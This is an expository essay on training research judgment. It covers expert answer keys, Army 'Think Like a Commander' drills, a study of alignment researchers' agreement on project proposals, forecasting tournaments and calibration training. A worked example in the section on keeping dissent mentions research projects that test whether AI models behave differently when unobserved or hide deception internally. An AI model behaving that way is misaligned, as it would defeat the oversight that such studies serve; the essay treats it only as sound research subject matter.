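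An alignment researcher choosing between two projects is also not trying to outwit an opponent, so a short written case, followed by a review with someone who knows the field, would resemble that choice more closely than a game about an AI crisis would. The case and review would also cost far less to repeat.

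## Can expert answers stand in for outcomes?

Reviewers need a standard to compare a trainee's answer to a written case with. If the real result is years away, they usually use an answer key written by experts. Trainees can then find out within minutes how their answers differ from the experts', but this helps only if the experts are right and people can learn from explanations as well as from results. Psychologists have tested whether people can learn from explanations in laboratory tasks with known correct answers.

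### Explaining the cues

In one such task, students saw statistics about baseball teams and predicted how many games each team had won. These statistics, the cues, predict wins well but not perfectly. Outcome feedback would tell a student how many games the team actually won. Task information tells the student how strongly each statistic is related to winning. Cognitive information tells the student how much weight their own predictions gave to each statistic.

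Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, had 133 students make these predictions, then return a week later for feedback and a second attempt. Students who received task information did better than those who received no feedback, but students who learned only about their own judgments did not. Adding information about their judgments to task information did not help further. Students rated all the kinds of feedback about equally helpful. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, found the same pattern with 323 students. Both experiments supported the conclusion of a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor that task information was the useful part of the feedback.

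Outcomes can be surprisingly unhelpful. The psychologists Hammond, Summers and Deane reported in 1973 that outcome feedback could even hold learners back when the cues were uncertain. A standard model of these tasks suggests why. In its simplest form,

accuracy = match × predictability × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between a person's predictions and the outcomes. Match is how closely the person's weighting of the cues follows the correct weighting, and predictability is how well the correct weighting predicts outcomes. Consistency is how steadily the person applies their own weighting. Suppose a learner has the weights exactly right (a match of 1) in a task with a predictability of 0.8. If they apply those weights every time, their accuracy is 0.8. If they change their approach after each surprising result, their consistency might fall to 0.7 and their accuracy to 1 × 0.8 × 0.7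 = 0.56, so they would do better to ignore the results.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers that used this model. In the learning experiments, accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. Gains in match and consistency combined were larger in experiments that provided task information, though its effect on overall accuracy was less clear. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive information helped. These comparisons were between different experiments, so other differences between the tasks could have affected the result.

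Outcomes can be hard to learn from even when luck plays no part. Adelman (1981) found that when the subject matter gave no hint of how the cues worked, people learned less from outcomes than from feedback about the task and their own judgments, even if the cues predicted the answer perfectly. A learner can see from a result that a prediction was too high without seeing which cue misled them. The three experiments in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* suggest that even basic guidance can help. Extra feedback had often failed in the type of task they used, but it worked if it helped people infer whether a higher value of each cue meant a higher or lower answer.

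In these experiments, the psychologists could calculate how the cues related to the answer, which nobody can do for a battle or a research project. Experts can only describe how they believe the cues work, so an expert key is second-hand task information.

### Think Like a Commander

The US Army built a training programme around this kind of key. Its researchers had noticed from Soviet chess manuals that Soviet trainers drilled good habits of thought, while other countries mostly explained principles. *Adaptive Thinking Training For Tactical Leaders* describes how Lussier and Shadrick adapted this drilling for officers. They identified eight themes from interviews and research with expert tacticians, including treating the enemy as someone who thinks, considering the terrain, and keeping track of time. Officers already knew these principles but tended to neglect them in demanding exercises.

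A session starts with a two- to four-minute video. Suppose it shows a moving company finding an obstacle across its route. Each captain has a few minutes to list what a commander should consider before deciding what to do. One captain writes about engineers who could clear the obstacle and the delay this would cause, but doesn't ask why the enemy put it there.

An instructor then leads a discussion in which the captains defend their points. Afterwards, the captains see a list of considerations from a panel of experts and tick the ones they had written down themselves. They also score the class as a whole, because the discussion may have covered nearly everything on the list. Without separate scores, a captain who found only half could think they had found it all. The software breaks down each captain's score by theme. A captain might learn that they found only 25% of the items about the enemy,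 and can then concentrate on the enemy in the next vignette, which usually allows less time.

The key covers what to notice, but there is no official solution. This seems wise, because experts who would choose different plans may still agree that a commander should ask about the obstacle. But as with the checklists for tactical decision games, a captain could get full marks and still make a terrible decision.

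Shadrick and Lussier (2004), in *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program*, report results for 24 captains at Fort Knox.

| Vignette | Minutes allowed | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6.21 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 9.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 10.33 |

The captains found 39% of the experts' items in the first vignette and 65% in the last, when they had a fifth of the time. They marked their own work, but an expert who checked it confirmed between 82% and 93% of the items they claimed. Shadrick and Lussier calculate that the captains went from 0.41 items a minute to 3.4. Much of that increase comes from the shorter time limit. If the captains had found the same average of 6.21 items in three minutes as they did in the first vignette, their rate would still have risen to 2.1 a minute.

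Every captain received the training, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from it. They all saw the vignettes in the same order, and the later ones may have been easier, although experts rated them about equally difficult. All seven vignettes also belonged to one larger scenario, which the captains would have come to know. The captains may also simply have learned what sort of thing the experts liked to list.

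In a later study, *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007) gave three vignettes to 143 officers without coaching or feedback. Their average score still rose from 31% on the first to 39% on the second. Familiarity alone could explain several points of the captains' 26-point gain, but probably not all of it.

The 2007 study mainly tested whether experienced officers scored higher. Those who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan found 40% of the items on average, compared with 33% for the others. Lieutenants found 31%, while captains, majors and lieutenant colonels all found 38% or 39%. So the key seems to capture something officers learn on the job, though the officers who had deployed may have differed from the others in other ways.

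### Did drills beat experience?

Shadrick and colleagues also compared these officers with the captains from 2004. None of the trained captains had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, but by their last vignette they scored well above captains who had spent up to a year there, and above the lieutenant colonels. The researchers suggested that drills might work better than learning from experience, including experience in large simulated battles.

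They also cautioned that the two groups had different vignettes and time limits, and that only the trained captains had learned about the eight themes and received coaching. The captains' first score is also a reason for doubt. Before discussing any vignettes, they found 39% of the items, about as many as the lieutenant colonels found in 2007, so either these captains were exceptional or the two tests were not equally hard.

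Neither study had a group that trained in simulated battles, so neither can show that drills are better. Drills do fit more decisions into an afternoon than a long exercise can. But a commander in the field also has to notice the obstacle while dealing with radio calls and tired subordinates, and nobody tested whether the captains did this better after the drills.

A fair test would train one group with drills and another with simulated battles for the same number of hours, then judge both on an exercise that neither had practised. Pleban, Vaughn and colleagues (2011) ran a somewhat similar trial of a different method, reported in *Training Platoon Leader Adaptive Thinking Skills in a Classroom Setting*. Lieutenants planned a mission and revised their plans as orders changed. Some also heard a lecture on the key points, and everyone then worked on a very different mission. The lecture made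 no significant difference. The trial could easily have missed a benefit, because it had only ten lieutenants in the comparison group and one day of training. But it shows that the Army could have tested Think Like a Commander in a similar way.

### Two ways to handle disagreement

ShadowBox is a training method that Gary Klein developed from an idea by the firefighter Neil Hintze. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points. At each one, they rank a few options, such as possible actions or pieces of information to look for, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, with a summary of the experts' reasons, and note what the experts considered that they themselves had missed. Because the experts don't need to be in the room, a small panel can teach many people.

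Klein and Joseph Borders evaluated the method with US soldiers and Marines in 2016. After a short course, trainees' rankings of options were closer to the experts' rankings than those of comparison groups were. The comparison groups make this better evidence than the Army had for its captains. But the test measured what the trainees had practised, which was matching the experts. It did not show whether their choices would have led to better results.

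Medical schools use the script concordance test mainly to assess judgment under uncertainty. Bernard Charlin and colleagues introduced it around 2000. Suppose a patient has chest pain after a long flight, and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then finds that pressing on the chest makes the pain worse. The student rates how this finding changes the likelihood of a clot on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 meaning no change.

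The score for an answer depends on how many members of a panel gave it. If nine of 15 doctors chose −1, four chose 0 and two chose −2, the student gets one point for −1, 4/9 of a point for 0, 2/9 for −2, and nothing for the other answers. This method reflects disagreement among the experts, but it also gives partial credit for mistakes, and full credit for a mistake that most of the panel shares. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage warned in 2013 that students might be able to raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale.

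Experienced doctors generally score higher on these tests than students do. That is encouraging, but the panel also consists of experienced doctors, who probably share much of their training with the high scorers, so the scores may partly reflect that shared training. The same doubt applies to the higher scores of senior army officers. For some medical questions, researchers have a better standard because they can count how often patients with clots have tender chests. Alignment research has few records of this kind.

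### How often do alignment researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement among alignment researchers while building a test for AI models at Anthropic. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 project proposals in sets of three, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the standard of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence in their scores for each set as weak, medium or strong. Each researcher then discussed the set with a partner and could change their scores.

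Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
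| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

The researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, though it seems to have done so when they were confident. Averaging two partners' original scores did not raise agreement, so the conversations may have added something. But the researchers also rated their confidence again after talking, and some may have stopped calling a judgment strong once a partner had questioned it. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, 30 of which involved one researcher's preferences. Even if all 58 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 56% to 80%.

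The last row is higher mainly because Baig and colleagues selected clear cases. They kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher had strong confidence after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. To see what this does, imagine 100 pairs. In ten of them, one proposal is clearly better, and a second researcher agrees 80% of the time. The other 90 are close, and a second researcher agrees half the time. Agreement over all 100 pairs is

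(10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.5) / 100 = 53%

If we throw away the close pairs, agreement rises to 80%, although nobody's judgment has improved.

Ten researchers each scored about 54 proposals, so pairing the proposals scored by the same person could yield roughly 14,000 preferences. Only 166 passed the filters. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Depending on which pairs they dropped, agreement could have ranged from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for about 40% of the final set.

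In most of the 92 proposal pairs, the two proposals came from different sets, and often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore estimated agreement by combining scores from different people. Agreement was 83% in the 50 proposal pairs where another researcher had scored both.

The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, gave the preferred answer 60% of the time, and most others did about as well as chance. Selecting clear cases makes sense for a test of AI models, which needs answers that most experts would accept, but a trainee who practised on these pairs would mostly learn to tell good proposals from weak ones. The filters remove closer choices, such as one between two reasonable six-month projects that a researcher's colleagues disagree about.

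Baig and colleagues also used a model to classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can clear these up. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. More careful reading won't settle these last two kinds of disagreement, and an answer key that gives only the winning proposal hides them.

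### The ceiling on a key

None of these figures measures how often the researchers were right. When two people disagree about which project is better, one of them must be wrong. If they agree 53% of the time, their average accuracy can be at most 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%. It could be much lower, because they may both be wrong when they agree.

Suppose a panel picks the better of two projects 65% of the time, and a trainee learns to match the panel's choice 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 choices, the panel is right about 650, and the trainee matches it on 585 of those. The panel is wrong about the other 350, and the trainee departs from it on 35, which makes the trainee right. This assumes that the trainee's misses have nothing to do with whether the panel is right. The trainee's accuracy is

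0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62

or 62%. Even a trainee who matched the panel every time would be right only 65% of the time.

| Panel's accuracy | Trainee matches 70% | Trainee matches 90% | Trainee matches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 65% | 56% | 62% | 65% |
| 80% | 62% | 74% | 80% |

With the 65% panel, a trainee who goes from matching 70% of answers to matching 90% gains only six points in accuracy. That gain could still be worthwhile, especially for a beginner who would otherwise do little better than chance. But a course that reported only the 20-point rise in agreement would greatly overstate the benefit.

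The 62% also assumes that the trainee is equally likely to disagree with the panel whether the panel is right or wrong. If the trainee disagreed only when the panel was wrong, the same 90% match would make them right 75% of the time. If they disagreed only when the panel was right, they would be right 55% of the time. Both trainees would get the same score against the panel's answers, so a trainer couldn't tell from the scores that one had better judgment than the panel. Exercises that compare alignment trainees with a mentor's ratings have the same problem, but benchmarks scored by real results do not.

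A trainee can also match the experts without learning anything about research. When Baig and colleagues showed AI models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, the models often based their predictions on which techniques a particular researcher liked. A trainee whose mentor loves a certain method could do the same.

A larger panel can give more accurate answers if its members make different mistakes. If five experts are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. That advantage disappears if they all learned the same mistaken idea. In 1980, most gastroenterologists would have blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. A student who suspected bacteria would have lost marks under any answer key they wrote, and adding more gastroenterologists would only have made the answer look more certain.

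### Keeping the dissent and the reasons

A trainer can avoid some of these problems by showing more than the majority's answer. Suppose ten researchers consider the two projects described earlier. Seven prefer to test whether models behave differently when nobody appears to be watching, because they doubt that current tools can tell deception from role-play inside a model. The other three expect models to recognise the behavioural tests, so they prefer to look for internal traces of deception.

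A trainee who saw only the majority's choice would learn which project to name next time. Seeing how the experts split, and why, would also teach the trainee what the choice depends on. The trainee could then spend a week checking whether an existing tool separates deception from role-play in a small model. If it does, the majority's main reason looks weaker, and the trainer can revise the answer key.

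Expert answers can stand in for outcomes only if someone on the panel disagrees. Researchers from one laboratory might all give the same answer for the same mistaken reason, so the trainer would need to find people with different views and collect their answers before they talk to one another.

Experts also can't always explain their judgments. Like the neonatal nurses, panel members might give more useful reasons when asked about particular cases, such as projects they worked on, where they can recall what they saw at the time and what made them continue or stop.

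## What do forecasting tournaments teach?

Forecasting tournaments score predictions against what happens, so they don't need a panel of experts to judge the answers. The organisers ask questions whose answers will be known within weeks or months, such as whether a president will still be in office on a given date. Participants answer with probabilities, revise them as news comes in, and get a score when the question closes.

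The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project won. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study had found that experts were poor at long-term political forecasting, co-led the project. It recruited thousands of volunteers and trained a random selection of them to test whether the training worked.

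### Scoring a probability

The tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast, added up over the possible outcomes. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance has also given a 30% chance to its not happening. If it happens, the score is

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

Lower is better, and scores run from 0 to 2. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.98. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way. (Some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score.)

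Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event is 70% likely, and says so, will score 0.42 on average. If they say 90% to sound decisive, they will average 0.50, the same as if they had said 50%.

The score reflects two skills. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen.

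| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for everything | Half the events happen | 0.50 |
| Ben | 80% for half the events, 20% for the rest | 80% and 20% of them happen | 0.32 |
| Carol | 95% for half the events, 5% for the rest | 80% and 20% of them happen | 0.365 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Ben and Carol are equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but Carol is overconfident. She could match Ben's score by making her probabilities less extreme, while Ann would have to learn more about the events she is forecasting.

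The volunteers forecast reasonably well. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years. Their scores averaged 0.30, where lower is better, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer equal odds.

### An hour of training

In the first year, some volunteers took a module on probability. It taught them to look for comparison classes to see how often similar events have happened, use historical trends and statistical models, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. Others took a module on scenarios, which taught them to question their assumptions and think through best and worst cases. The project merged the modules in the second year and added advice about politics in the third, such as finding out who holds power and what they want. Each version took about an hour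 or less.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared trained and untrained forecasters over all four years.

| Year | Training | Trained | Untrained | Score, trained | Score, untrained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 119 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 113 | 152 (same group) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 2 | Both | 205 | 194 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 12% |
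| 3 | Both, plus politics | 97 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 6% |
| 4 | Both, plus politics | 102 | 131 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 7% |

Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by a statistically significant margin every year. Adjusted for question difficulty, the margin was about 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation among forecasters, which is a lot for an hour of training. The trained group was still ahead at the end of each season, which lasted about nine months. The untrained group took no substitute course, so a little of the gain could come from feeling encouraged, but that effect would probably wear off before the season ended.

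### Why comparison classes stood out

In 2003, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues point out that only about 13% of all countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the past, so an analyst had good reason to make a higher estimate. But an analyst who started at 17% would have needed strong evidence to reach near certainty.

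In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts had an average score of 0.17 when the explanation cited comparison classes (580 explanations), compared with 0.37 when no box was ticked. (These scores adjust for the question, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) The political principles showed no such benefit.

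The forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this is only a correlation. Better forecasters may have used comparison classes more. The ticks can also mislead in the same data. For example, forecasts that cited "post-mortem analysis" had by far the worst average score, 1.04, but reviewing past mistakes presumably didn't make the forecasts worse. Chang and colleagues think people did these reviews mostly after a forecast had gone badly.

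The first-year results are also evidence against giving comparison classes all the credit. In Chang and colleagues' sample, the scenario module helped about as much as the probability module, even though it did not feature comparison classes. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) did report that the probability module was more effective in a larger sample that included people working in teams. Settling the matter would require teaching comparison classes to one random group and the other principles to another.

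Good reasoning can also lead to a bad score. One question in 2011 asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which matched how often such incidents had happened, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Such accidents largely cancel out across a hundred questions, but not across a few research projects.

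Feedback on forecasters' reasoning would help if someone could give it reliably. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score more than 55,000 of the tournament's written explanations for 60 patterns, such as using base rates or oversimplifying. A combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. Human raters did worse and seem to have favored longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A mentor who reads project proposals might easily make the same mistake.

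### A year of experience made no difference

Many volunteers returned for another season and stayed in the same group, trained or untrained. In the second year, untrained veterans scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the veterans did slightly worse (0.36 against 0.33). Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from having taken part before.

This comparison is biased in both directions. The top 2% of forecasters had moved to elite teams, which made the remaining veterans look worse, but people who sign up for another nine months are probably keener than average. Still, the second-year figures make it unlikely that a year's experience helped untrained forecasters even half as much as an hour of training. These veterans had answered dozens of questions and seen their scores, which is far more feedback than most researchers get on their choice of projects.

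People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. Chang and colleagues call this "targeted practice", and it suggests that reconsidering a question builds skill. But the tournament averaged a forecaster's score over every day a question was open, so anyone who updated could improve their average just by reading the news. A comment in the forum thread *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?* raises this objection.

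Suppose two people give an event a 60% chance on the first day of a 100-day question, and the event happens. One never updates the forecast and scores 0.32. The other sees a decisive opinion poll halfway through, moves to 90%, and averages 0.17. The second person was more diligent, but we have no evidence that they interpreted the original information better.

Updating can't explain the whole effect of training, though. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they controlled for how early and how often people forecast. In the first year, training also improved the forecasts people made in a question's first week. Among people working alone, those with probability training scored 0.40 that week, compared with 0.44 for those with no training.

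### Who stayed in the comparison

Only about 7% of people formally dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second, but Chang and colleagues included only those who had answered more than 30 questions in a season. The first year began with an average of 177 people in each group. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 86% of the untrained forecasters passed that threshold, compared with about two-thirds of the trained ones. Mellers and colleagues also found that trained forecasters attempted fewer questions that year. The trained forecasters who were included may therefore have been unusually committed.

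Reassuringly, Mellers and colleagues found a benefit in the first year when they analysed almost everyone who had started. The later years are harder to interpret because veterans had decided whether to return, so newcomers provide a cleaner test. Chang and colleagues report that trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth years, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the three years gives an advantage of about 0.27 standard deviations, which would be significant.

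No single year had enough newcomers to show reliably whether training helped them. Even in the fourth year, with 88 trained and 119 untrained newcomers, a comparison would fail to detect a benefit of 0.27 standard deviations about half the time. The pooled figure suggests that the benefit for a typical newcomer is near the bottom of the 0.3 to 0.6 range for all forecasters.

The volunteers were also unusual. They needed a degree to enter and took about two hours of tests, and almost two-thirds had postgraduate training. They resemble alignment researchers in education, though they had volunteered to forecast politics in their spare time.

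Forecasters could also choose which questions to answer. The researchers adjusted for this by comparing each person only with others who had answered the same question. But in the third year, the training told people to pick subjects they knew better than others did, so some of that year's 6% gain could have come from skipping questions on subjects they knew less well.

### Teams, superforecasters and averages

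Training was only part of how the Good Judgment Project won. Mellers and colleagues also randomly assigned some people to teams, whose members shared news and criticised one another's arguments online. After the first year, the project put the 60 best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. The table shows second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

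| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle of the period when a question was open, working in a team improved scores by 0.07 or 0.08, about twice as much as training did. Team members had also learned how to criticise forecasts constructively, so the improvement is the effect of teamwork combined with some coaching. The scores don't show whether team members would have forecast any better alone afterwards.

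The superforecasters did best by a wide margin, but much of their lead came from selection. Skill was quite stable. The gap between the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, ranked after only 25 questions had closed, persisted for the rest of the two years. Elite teams may have made good forecasters better, and their members certainly worked hard, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. But all the top performers went into elite teams, so nobody knows how well they would have done otherwise.

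Combining forecasts improves accuracy without teaching the forecasters anything. If three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens, their scores average 0.23. The average of their forecasts, 70%, gets a better score of 0.18. The project's best formula also gave some forecasters more weight, discounted old forecasts and pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. A research group could combine its members' forecasts in the same way when choosing projects, but this wouldn't improve their judgment.

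### Learning to be less sure

Psychologists were training calibration long before the tournament. In the usual exercise, people answer general-knowledge questions, say how confident they are, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants 11 sessions of 200 questions. The participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had much the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

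Such quick learning would make sense if people mainly learn to lower their numbers, as Carol could. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) provides good evidence for this. The researchers tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The course teaches people to imagine that their answer is wrong and explain why, and to ask themselves whether they would rather bet on their answer or on a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence.

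In one test, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They were badly overconfident before the course and much better calibrated after it. In the other test, they judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was bigger. They were underconfident before the course, and it made them more so. Analysts who improved most on one test were no more likely to improve on the other. If Kelly and Mandel had used only the first test, the course would have looked like a great success.

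Perfect calibration on ranges can be worthless, because anyone can get the right answer into 90% of their ranges by making nine out of ten absurdly wide. Stone and Opel (2000) trained people to judge slides of artworks and found that feedback on how well their confidence had matched their results improved their calibration, but that they had to learn about art to get better at telling the artworks apart.

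The experiment *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used an AI system as the teacher. The 300 participants judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show cancer. In the first round, they learned the right answer after every picture. They classified about 70% correctly, yet almost half their forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%. They then practised alongside an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked alone.

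One group saw cautious probabilities from the AI, another saw probabilities that matched its high accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts. Only the first group became better calibrated; its calibration error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. Accuracy at classifying the pictures rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. So the cautious AI seems mainly to have taught people to sound less certain. This helped because they had been far too certain, but it could well have worsened the calibration of people who were underconfident, like Kelly and Mandel's analysts on the true-or-false test.

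### Games against bias

Computer games have had better results than the lessons on cognitive biases for medical students, perhaps because players make biased choices themselves and get personal feedback on them. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared games with training videos in two experiments. City, University of London summarizes the results.

| Biases | Reduction from game, at once | Reduction from game, later | Reduction from video, at once | Reduction from video, later |
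|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias and two others | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Anchoring and two others | 32% | 24% | 25% | 19% |

These figures come from tests of the biases the training covered. Sellier and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test, in which business students played a game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Some played it before working on a business case in one of their courses and others played it afterwards. Nobody told them the case was related to the game. According to PsyPost, those who had already played were more likely to choose the best solution.

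This is one of the few studies to find that training improved a decision people didn't know was a test. But it is a single experiment with a single case, in which confirmation bias leads to the wrong answer. Researchers who find a surprising result often face the same risk, so a game like this might help them look for a bug. It is less obvious how it would help them choose between two projects.

### Somebody else wrote the questions

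One tournament question was whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, defined as at least 20 people infected and five dead. Before anyone made a forecast, IARPA had decided that bird flu in China was worth asking about, chosen the thresholds and set a closing date. Neither the forecasters nor the researchers who trained them had to do this work.

The tournament shows that a short course can help people assign better probabilities to well-posed questions, at least those that close within about a year. Alignment researchers could use this skill. For example, the researcher with two possible projects could estimate the chance that the behavioural tests will find a difference of at least ten percentage points by the end of June, and could learn within months how accurate such estimates are.

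The researcher might give that project an 80% chance of a clear result and the search for traces of deception a 30% chance, and both estimates might be perfectly calibrated. The search may still be the better choice if its result would change what other people do and the first project's result would only confirm what everyone expects. The tournament didn't test whether its training helps people judge which result would matter more, because nobody scored the forecasters on which questions were worth asking.

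## Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over to long-term ones?

Most questions in the IARPA tournament closed within six months. Alignment researchers also have to judge questions that take much longer to resolve, such as whether a method for detecting deception will still work on AI systems ten years from now. A researcher who practises by predicting this week's experimental results is assuming that skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

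Training long-term judgment with short-term questions works only if the practice improves people's answers to long-term questions, which a correlation between the two kinds of accuracy wouldn't show. Chess lessons in schools failed a similar test of whether practice at one skill improves others. Nobody appears to have trained a randomly chosen group of forecasters and scored them ten years later, so the available evidence is only about whether short-term and long-term accuracy are correlated.

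The same uncertainty applies to AI forecasters. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question.

Old predictions are little help in measuring long-term accuracy. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score that prediction without knowing what counts as reliable. Past forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises seem never to have checked whether the predictions came true.

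### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes a tournament designed to fill this gap. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some answers would be known within two years and others not until 2100. Participants could win money for accuracy and for persuading one another.

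The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. Few people changed their minds in four months of discussion, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. Their accuracy on the short-term questions might help us decide which group to believe.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

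Participants did badly on questions about AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
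| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but the four results were hardly independent, because the same advances in language models drove them all. On climate technology, the experts were further off. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon removal.

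### What the missing correlation means

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

The comparison was between short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs, because nobody knows the long-run answers. It therefore doesn't show that accurate short-range forecasters are no better than others at long-range questions. Suppose the best possible estimate of some long-term risk is 4%. The most accurate short-range forecasters all say 4%, while half of the least accurate say 1% and the other half say 7%. Both groups average 4%, so accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the most accurate short-range forecasters also gave the best estimate of the long-term risk.

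The result is equally compatible with no carry-over. The 38 questions may also be a poor measure of skill, because many concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, and a forecaster could score well on them by predicting that little would happen.

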